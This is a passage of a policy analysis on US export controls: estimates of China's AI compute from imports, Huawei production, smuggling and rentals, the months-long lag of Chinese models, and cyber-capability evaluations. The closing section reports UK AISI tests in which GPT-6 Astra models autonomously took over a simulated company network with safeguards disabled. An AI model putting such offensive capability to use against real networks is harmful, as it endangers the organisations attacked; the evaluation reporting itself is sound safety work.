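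## How far the controls have cut China's computing power

Supporters of a slowdown assume that China is short of chips, as do those who hope that Beijing would accept a limit on frontier AI in return for more chips. Defenders of the export controls credit them with the shortage. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026), a former senior official at the National Security Council, calls compute China's "principal chokepoint in the AI race" and argues that Chinese chips are falling further behind, largely because of American and allied controls.

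Feith told the senators that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He also cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Chinese executives complain of shortages and brokers make great efforts to smuggle chips, and Feith takes both as signs of "a policy that is biting".

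Huawei's chips supply only part of China's computing power. Chinese companies also use chips they bought legally, smuggled chips, and chips they rent abroad. The more computing power they get from these sources, the less the controls have shifted the balance of power.

### Counting the chips

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many 8-bit operations per second. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) adds up every source of supply and estimates a total of about 2.8 million. Its figures for legal imports and Chinese production come mostly from company reports and Epoch AI data. It estimates smuggling and rentals with a simulation that draws random values for the unknown quantities.

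| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, reached nearly the same total. A reader commenting on the article cited an official Chinese figure of 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

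The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the time. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The table applies those shares to the 20 million and shows how the ratio of US to Chinese compute depends on what you count.

| What is counted | American side | Chinese side | Ratio |
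|---|---|---|---|
| Chips located in each country | 14.4 million | 2.0 million | 7 |
| The same, but giving China the chips it rents | 14.3 million | 2.8 million | 5 |
| Chips in China against all others in the world | 18.2 million | 1.8 million | 10 |

Parrack's ratio of nine is near the top of this range. A Chinese lab can train on a rented chip as well as on its own, so the ratio of five, which includes rented chips, is the best guide to what the two countries could do at the end of 2025. If Washington cut off the rentals, the ratio would rise to about eight. The figure of five is approximate, because ChinaTalk's range for the Chinese total is consistent with ratios from three to eight.

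Other datasets measure slightly different things. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips, not who uses them, so it would count a server that an American cloud company rents to ByteDance as the American company's. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares large computing clusters that researchers have verified, and warns that its figures for China are lower bounds. A method that depends on public information will tend to miss more in China, where companies have reasons to hide restricted chips.

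### What China bought legally

China bought roughly 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the first controls in October 2022, by ChinaTalk's count. Over the following year it bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s, the versions with slower links. The technology analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion that year.

Chinese companies next bought about 1.5 million H20s for almost $18 billion before the American government stopped sales in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. In processing power, these chips equal only 224,000 H100s, but in memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models, they match about 1.25 million H200s. The compute ratio therefore understates China's ability to run AI.

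Since then, legal imports have almost stopped. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The US government began licensing H200s case by case in January 2026, but Feith says none had reached China by April. In late November Tao described a halt in shipments of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200.

### What China makes

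Nvidia supplied 2.2 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* nevertheless finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new computing power. These findings can both be true because chips differ in computing power. If all of Nvidia's chips were H20s, they would provide about 330,000 H100-equivalents, while Huawei's roughly 800,000 chips provide about 550,000.

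Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. These estimates put the total computing power of Huawei's chips at less than 4% of Nvidia's, with an upper bound of 6%. That is higher than the figure Feith used, but it still supports his point about Huawei. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, can do about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia started shipping in 2022.

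Even this output depends on foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's chips in 2026 use slower memory in place of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Of the rest, 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million HBM stacks before the United States restricted their export in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

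The processors have a similar history. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million of them from TSMC in violation of the controls. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, contains two processors, so this was enough for more than 1.4 million chips. Much of China's apparent production in 2024 and 2025 therefore relied on these processors, and it is not yet clear what Chinese factories can produce without them.

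Chinese firms will find it hard to replace these parts quickly. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, considers such advanced manufacturing the main bottleneck, while Epoch AI thinks memory is scarcer for now. American and allied controls restrict both. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times that much memory, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach 11%.

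China's prospects are better in the long term. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make chips with the combined computing power of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s in 2030, under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory plants. That would still be less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but several times China's current total. Chan thinks the controls slow China's AI development in the near term but may speed up its chip industry later.

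China's largest data centres are small by American standards too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. If this estimate and ChinaTalk's count are right, Colossus 2 alone has more computing power than all the chips China had made.

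### What smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Feith was using this report when he told the Senate that smuggling supplied about a third of China's compute. The report leaves out rented chips, and including them lowers the share to between a fifth and a quarter.

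The figure blends two estimates. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or were diverted by smugglers. Epoch AI lowers this count to allow for false allegations, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by what each probably sells, which gives 700,000. The main unknown is how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's best guess is a quarter, with a range of 10% to 80%. A 10% detection rate would imply eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

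Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people connected to the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to ship servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers. Accounts of the indictment differ on how much they shipped in April and May 2025. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, gives $150 million and Epoch AI gives $510 million. Adding the case to ChinaTalk's simulation raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000. Another large indictment could change these totals again.

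The other case is Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia's inspections accounted for only about 86,000 of them. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's simulation allows that none did. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records and concluded that the records almost certainly understate how many chips smugglers have diverted.

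### What trade records add

Customs statistics can reveal smuggling even if nobody gets caught. Nanos and colleagues point out in SemiAnalysis (4 December) that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it sends a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's. The gap therefore measures Taiwanese servers that reached China indirectly.

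Many of these servers could be ordinary ones, which share a customs code with AI servers but need no licence. To tell them apart, Nanos and colleagues divide the value of the trade by the number of units. Servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, roughly the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's recent chips. The average price jumped in 2026, when Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade was worth at least $11 billion. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy 220,000 chips, equivalent to about 550,000 H100s if they were all B200s.

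Epoch AI found a similar but smaller gap in earlier records. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggled goods can appear in China's official statistics because Chinese law doesn't forbid selling chips that the United States restricts, so an importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

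The records are good evidence that expensive servers reach China by indirect routes. They can't show which chips are inside, whether a particular sale broke American law, or who ended up using the servers. Nanos and colleagues note that servers traded through Malaysia have a higher average price than those sent to the United States. This suggests that AI servers make up a larger share of the Malaysian trade, but the United States still imports far more of them.

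SemiAnalysis makes a larger claim, which these records can't support alone. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the models Nvidia designed for Chinese customers. They took the figure from the firm's Accelerator Model, which tracks where chips go after they leave the factory. The firm has long found that more chips leave the factories than turn up in known data centres outside China. Some of the missing chips could be in warehouses or unreported data centres.

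Converting gigawatts into chips adds more uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives up to 1.5 million chips, which works out to one kilowatt each. An H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts with cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could run a million of them. The same power could run enough B200s to equal about 1.8 million H100s. Both estimates are well above Epoch AI's median of 660,000, but SemiAnalysis also counts most of 2026. The $11 billion of trade in 2026 would account for only about half a gigawatt, so the rest must come from earlier years or from private data.

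Outsiders can't check the calculation without buying SemiAnalysis's Accelerator Model, and a dramatic finding is good advertising for the firm. But its customers would have reason to leave if its data kept turning out to be wrong.

### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) recounts that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, denied for years that there was any evidence of smuggling.

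Jensen Huang admitted in a closed interview with House members on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. He added that he hadn't suspected Megaspeed of doing so.

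Senators were sceptical. Hendrix reports that Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying repeatedly to justify his sales to China. A Republican senator has asked for Commerce Department letters that would show whether officials had warned Nvidia.

Huang's admission is convincing evidence that smuggling happens, because it contradicts his earlier statements and exposes his company to more investigations, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how much. Days earlier, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. The administration was evidently not ready to confirm that publicly, whatever its intelligence agencies knew.

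### What China rents abroad

Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's estimate. The author added up the clusters that Chinese companies are known to use, mostly in Southeast Asia, and then allowed for clusters that haven't been identified. The biggest unknown is a site in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. He asked all four major American cloud companies how much of their compute Chinese customers use, and none would tell him.

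He doubts that Chinese labs can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This is probably too cautious, since the chips in a data centre mostly exchange data with each other during training, and a lab in Beijing can send its training text in advance. Chinese rules on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

Rented and smuggled chips make up about half of the ChinaTalk total, and Grunewald's estimate is similar. So China has about twice the compute it would have if the controls had stopped all smuggling and remote access. The November 2026 rule on remote access was meant to reduce rentals, and it may already be doing so. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks have frozen loans for data centres there, and that operators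 with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

### What China would have had without the controls

To measure the effect of the controls, you have to guess how many chips China would have bought without them. One starting point is the year to October 2023, when Nvidia could still sell China chips nearly as good as its best. It earned $9 billion there that year, about a fifth of its revenue. The table shows how much the controls had cut China's compute by the end of 2025, depending on what share of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents China would otherwise have had.

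| China's share without controls | Its compute without controls | Reduction to the actual 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 million | about 5% |
| 20% | 4 million | about 30% |
| 25% | 5 million | about 45% |

The controls therefore probably reduced China's computing power modestly, though the reduction could have been close to zero. Chinese companies smuggled chips, rented computing power and used Huawei's chips to make up for much of what they couldn't buy.

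The controls should have a much larger effect in 2026, because Nvidia's output has grown so fast. A fifth of that year's output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies will make about 1.1 million, assuming Huawei's share of Chinese production stays the same. China would have to smuggle, rent or legally import the other 3.5 million in one year, more than twice what it had smuggled and rented by the end of 2025. The compute ratio would rise from about five to nearly six if China doubled its smuggled and rented chips during 2026, and to about eight if it added none. Feith's claim is therefore more convincing for 2026 than for earlier years.

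Lack of money would also have held China back. A B300 costs about $40,000 and has roughly the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so those 4.6 million H100-equivalents would cost about $74 billion. Chan notes that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. If Chinese companies could have spent only $40 billion on chips in 2026, they would have bought about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, still more than double China's own production.

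The controls are partly responsible for the gap in spending, because companies have less reason to budget for chips they can't get. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said that money was never his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*. The controls also make Chinese spending less effective. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar buys less than a third as much arithmetic on Huawei's Ascend 950DT as on a B300.

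Chinese companies wanted more American chips. They had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to IFP, though buyers in a shortage often order more than they need. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

Beijing is partly responsible for how few H200s reached China. Feith suggests that some officials want to force Chinese labs to use Huawei's chips, and that others may be holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in January, enough to increase the compute inside China by nearly 40%, though it is unclear how many BIS would have licensed. Before July 2025, American rules were the main limit on legal sales of Nvidia's chips to China. Since then, Beijing has been limiting them as well.

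## How far Chinese models trail American ones, and why

At the end of 2025 the United States had about five times as much compute as China, counting the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. The best public American models are only two to eight months ahead, depending on the estimate. By several measures, the gap in models has shrunk since the chip controls began.

### How to count the months

A Chinese model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first American model to reach the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this measure to open-weight models, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so the paper's figure is also an estimate of China's lag.

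Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September, so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. The best public American model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

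Small changes in score can move this figure a lot, because the American frontier rises in steps. If K3.1 Pro had scored 14 points lower, level with Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, the first American model to match it would have been Fable 5, from 9 June, and the lag at release would have been 148 days. The starting date matters less. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro online since 23 October, and counting from that day gives a lag of 52 days.

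The lag also grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese model comes out. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July. If no open model beat it before K3.1 Pro arrived some 100 days later, the lag had grown to about 195 days. The average lag over the whole period is therefore longer than the lag on a release day.

### Why the answers range from two months to eight

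Other groups have measured the gap with different tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks open models on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's other main scale. Two sources look only at hacking: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several more estimates.

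| Source (2026) | Models | What the tests cover | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own figures, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | about 2 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 2.2 |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, programming, science, mathematics, abstract reasoning | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 on average |
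| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September | Open models | Furniture assembly, from photos | about 7 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | about 3 |

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails American models range from two months to eight, although everyone tested the same model. CAISI uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and gives its five subjects equal weight. V4 Pro scores 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scores 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 has about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

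V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and about as well in science, but it did worse in the other subjects. On PortBench, a private test in which models translate programs into another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a set of hacking challenges, V4 Pro scored 32% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%.

Part of the difference may come from tuning. Training a model on material resembling a famous benchmark raises its score more than its ability, and a developer can't do this for a test it has never seen. But only two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were kept private, and V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which were public. It seems to be weaker at long tasks with many steps, whether or not its developers could prepare for them. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one of the science tests, so there is no sign that DeepSeek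 misreported its scores. DeepSeek chose benchmarks on which its model does well, while CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

Kimi K3 shows the same unevenness. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that on its release in July, K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of designing web pages. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

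Chinese models have since improved at hacking, but so have American ones. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, finds that the Chinese model, from October, is about as good at hacking as the Anthropic model, from June. That is a lag of four to five months, and the institute concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

A fair estimate is that Chinese models trail American ones by two to four months in everyday office work and programming, and by four to seven months in cyberattacks, which are a large part of what the US government fears.

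### Models that the comparisons leave out

Public comparisons count a model from the day people can use it, and Raschka warns that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations that defend software. An index of public models would leave out Mythos Preview.

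Suppose an American lab uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese lab waits one month. The American lead would then be three months longer than the gap between public releases, and the 64-day gap for K3.1 Pro would become about five months. The longer figure matters more for recursive self-improvement, since a lab can use an unreleased model for research. The public gap matters more for businesses because they can only use released models.

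Counting closed Chinese models could shorten the estimated lag. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights and claimed that it rivals the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Outsiders can test the model online, but a comparison of open-weight models excludes it. If Qwen4-Max is better than K3.1 Pro, China's lag is shorter than Raschka's three months. DeepSeek's experience with CAISI is a reason to wait for independent tests before accepting Alibaba's claim.

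The measured gap also depends on the index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 58. Opus 5.5 came out in September, so on this index K3.1 Pro was less than two months behind at its launch.

### The lead since the first chip controls

When the first broad export controls took effect in October 2022, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and few people were measuring the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI has calculated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The table lists later Chinese models and the state of the controls when each was released. The lags are from Raschka and *How far behind is open-source AI?*.

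| Release | Model | Lag in months | Index | Chip controls at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | 9.8 | Intelligence | Memory controls just added |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | Progress | Diffusion rule just issued |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 | Intelligence | H200 licences case by case |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | Intelligence | The same |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3.1 | Progress | The same; BIS about to review rentals |
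| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 | Progress | Remote-access rule two weeks away |

The lag shortened even though Washington tightened the controls in 2023 and again in late 2024. The drop from 9.8 months to 4.3 in a few weeks exaggerates the change, because the two figures come from different indexes and cover different kinds of model. R1 was DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI had released the first such model only in September 2024. SemiAnalysis divides the history into eras and uses different benchmarks for each, because the tests that distinguished between models in 2023 no longer do.

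Other measures show less movement. Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models at about 7 points on its index in October 2025. In May 2026 it put the gap at 8 points, and the average lag had grown from three months to four. On hacking, UK AISI found that the lag fell to 4–7 months, from 6–10 months through most of 2025. CAISI found in November 2025 that the best Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, still trailed the leading American ones. Overall, the gap seems to have narrowed in 2024 and early 2025 and to have moved up and down since.

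### Why the lead is so short

Compute grows so fast that even a large advantage is worth only a limited number of months. Suppose the leading American lab triples its compute every year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Together they give a ninefold improvement. A Chinese lab with the same methods and growth, but with r times less compute, reaches each level later by

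12 × ln(r) / ln(9) months.

If r, the ratio of American to Chinese compute, is 3.5, which is Parrack's ratio for individual labs, the lag is about seven months. It rises to about nine months if r is 5 and 12 months if r is 9. Doubling the American advantage adds less than four months. The growth rates are round numbers and real labs differ in many other ways, but CAISI's estimate of eight months is about what the difference in compute alone would produce. A three-month lag is harder to explain because it corresponds to a ratio of only 1.7.

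#### Chips bought early or rented

China's overall chip shortage matters less for training one model than for running many copies. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted, could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% of its rated speed. That is about 90 times the compute used to train DeepSeek V3.

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. This is good evidence that chips bought before the ban kept DeepSeek competitive. It is weaker evidence about the much larger models of 2026. Chinese labs could have rented the additional chips those models needed, but most don't publish where they train.

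#### More efficient methods

V3 also shows that better methods can save a lot of compute. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND rule. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model released five months earlier, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. V3 outperformed it in DeepSeek's own tests with less than a tenth of the compute.

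In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability.

In the formula above, methods twice as efficient as the American ones would cut the lag by almost four months. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs could adopt them too. Efficiency can keep a Chinese lab ahead of where its chip supply would put it only if the lab keeps finding new savings, or if American labs have less need to pursue them.

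#### Open publication

Chinese labs learn from each other and from what American labs reveal. Moonshot openly based the design of Kimi K2, its 2025 model, on DeepSeek V3, so it didn't have to spend compute finding out whether that design worked at a large scale. OpenAI did not publish how it trained its first reasoning model, but the model's release showed other labs that the approach was worth trying, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later. Followers also avoid repeating many of the experiments that failed.

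This explains why a lag can be shorter than the compute ratio suggests, but not how Chinese labs have kept up since American labs became more secretive, unless Chinese publications now supply most of what they need.

#### Copying American models

Americans accuse Chinese labs of distilling American models. The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's poor hacking results fit this accusation. A lab can copy only what a model shows its users, and American companies try to block requests for cyberattacks, so a copied model would presumably be good at building web pages but bad at hacking. But a lab that gave its model little training in hacking would get the same results without copying anything.

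Fasano and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side, although their employer, Anthropic, has accused Chinese labs of distillation. They found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Zhipu could not have bought access to Mythos Preview in the usual way. It may have learned from other American models, but their safeguards would have made that harder.

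The timing of Chinese releases may also be evidence that the labs relied on distillation. American companies and agencies tightened their measures against it in the late summer of 2026, and for more than two months afterwards Chinese labs released little that attracted attention. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), writes that many people took the silence as proof of copying. He considers K3.1 Pro the clearest counterexample, since it improved while the measures were in force. He also repeats Moonshot's statement that K3's gains came from its own architecture.

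Neither the silence nor the recovery is strong evidence about the effect of copying. GLM-5.3 was out by mid-September, so the silence was incomplete, and two months is a normal interval between large models. Moonshot could also have collected the outputs of American models before the measures began. Copying probably helps explain why Chinese models trail by two or three months on general tests and by longer on hacking, but these results can't show how much it contributes.

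#### Controls that take years to bite

The controls had probably reduced China's compute only modestly by the end of 2025, and labs trained the models of early 2026 mostly on chips they already had. Defenders of the controls and critics who think they don't work would therefore both expect a short American lead so far, but they disagree about 2027.

K3.1 Pro is slight evidence against the defender's view, because it came out late in a year when the shortage should have been getting worse. But it may not have needed a new pretraining run. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built it on the same base as K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and improved it mainly through reinforcement learning. Moonshot says it used much more compute for reinforcement learning than before. It had enough chips for that, though perhaps not for a larger base model.

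### What Chinese developers say about compute, and the outlook for 2027

Several Chinese developers, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, have said publicly that compute holds them back. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to use more.

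At a conference in Beijing the following month, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI put a massive amount of compute into next-generation research while his team was "stretched thin" by serving customers. He estimated a 20% chance or less that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, said at the same event that the gap with the United States "may actually be widening".

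Developers have a motive to complain about a chip shortage, since it excuses a weak model and adds to the pressure for more imports. But Tang spoke within days of Zhipu's listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange, when a founder has good reason to sound confident. Lin's account also fits the compute ratio. When chips are scarce, serving more customers can slow work on a company's next model.

Tang's warning has not come true on the public indexes. Ten months after he spoke, K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days behind. Forecasts of a wider gap in 2027 rest mainly on chips. CFR's analysis of China's chip deficit projected that Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, and the remote-access rule now also threatens China's supply of rented chips.

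How much that would widen the lead depends on how much progress the extra compute produces. If the compute ratio rises from five to between six and eight, as seems likely by the end of 2026, the lead would grow by only one to two and a half months under the formula above. Parrack's estimate of research speed implies that it would grow by almost six months a year. The past three years fit the smaller figure better, though that may change as AI takes over research.

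The first large Chinese model that needs a new pretraining run will be a better test of the export controls than K3.1 Pro was. If it comes out in 2027, trails the American frontier by no more than three months, and does as well on private tests as on public ones, it will be hard to argue that the controls just need more time to take effect.

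## Whether better models bring military and economic power

The American lead in 2027, whether three months or nine, matters only if the United States can use that time to do something China can't yet do or prevent. Trump and Amodei disagree about slowing AI development, but both assume the United States can use its lead this way. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Claims about faster science, new weapons and large numbers of AI workers are still mostly forecasts.

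### Breaking into a simulated company

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026). Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier tests the institute had left a weak route for models to find, but this time it left none. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems without human help.

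| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the UK's hardest cyber test took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute that built the test network had spent five months on it and expected it to stay difficult for much longer.

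Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict such work in the models' public versions. The network ran automatic protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders, and one set of Windows security features was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access than the institute intended, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold.

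The test therefore can't show whether either model could break into a real company undetected, but it does show how much a few months can matter. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and on this network Sol always failed and Astra always succeeded. Chinese models trail in hacking by about four to seven months. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so the difference between Sol and Astra may be smaller than it looks.

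In April, by comparison, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish UK AISI's easier network, but it did so in only three of ten attempts. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The institute thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models.

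The security company Irregular got less dramatic results in a test that used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

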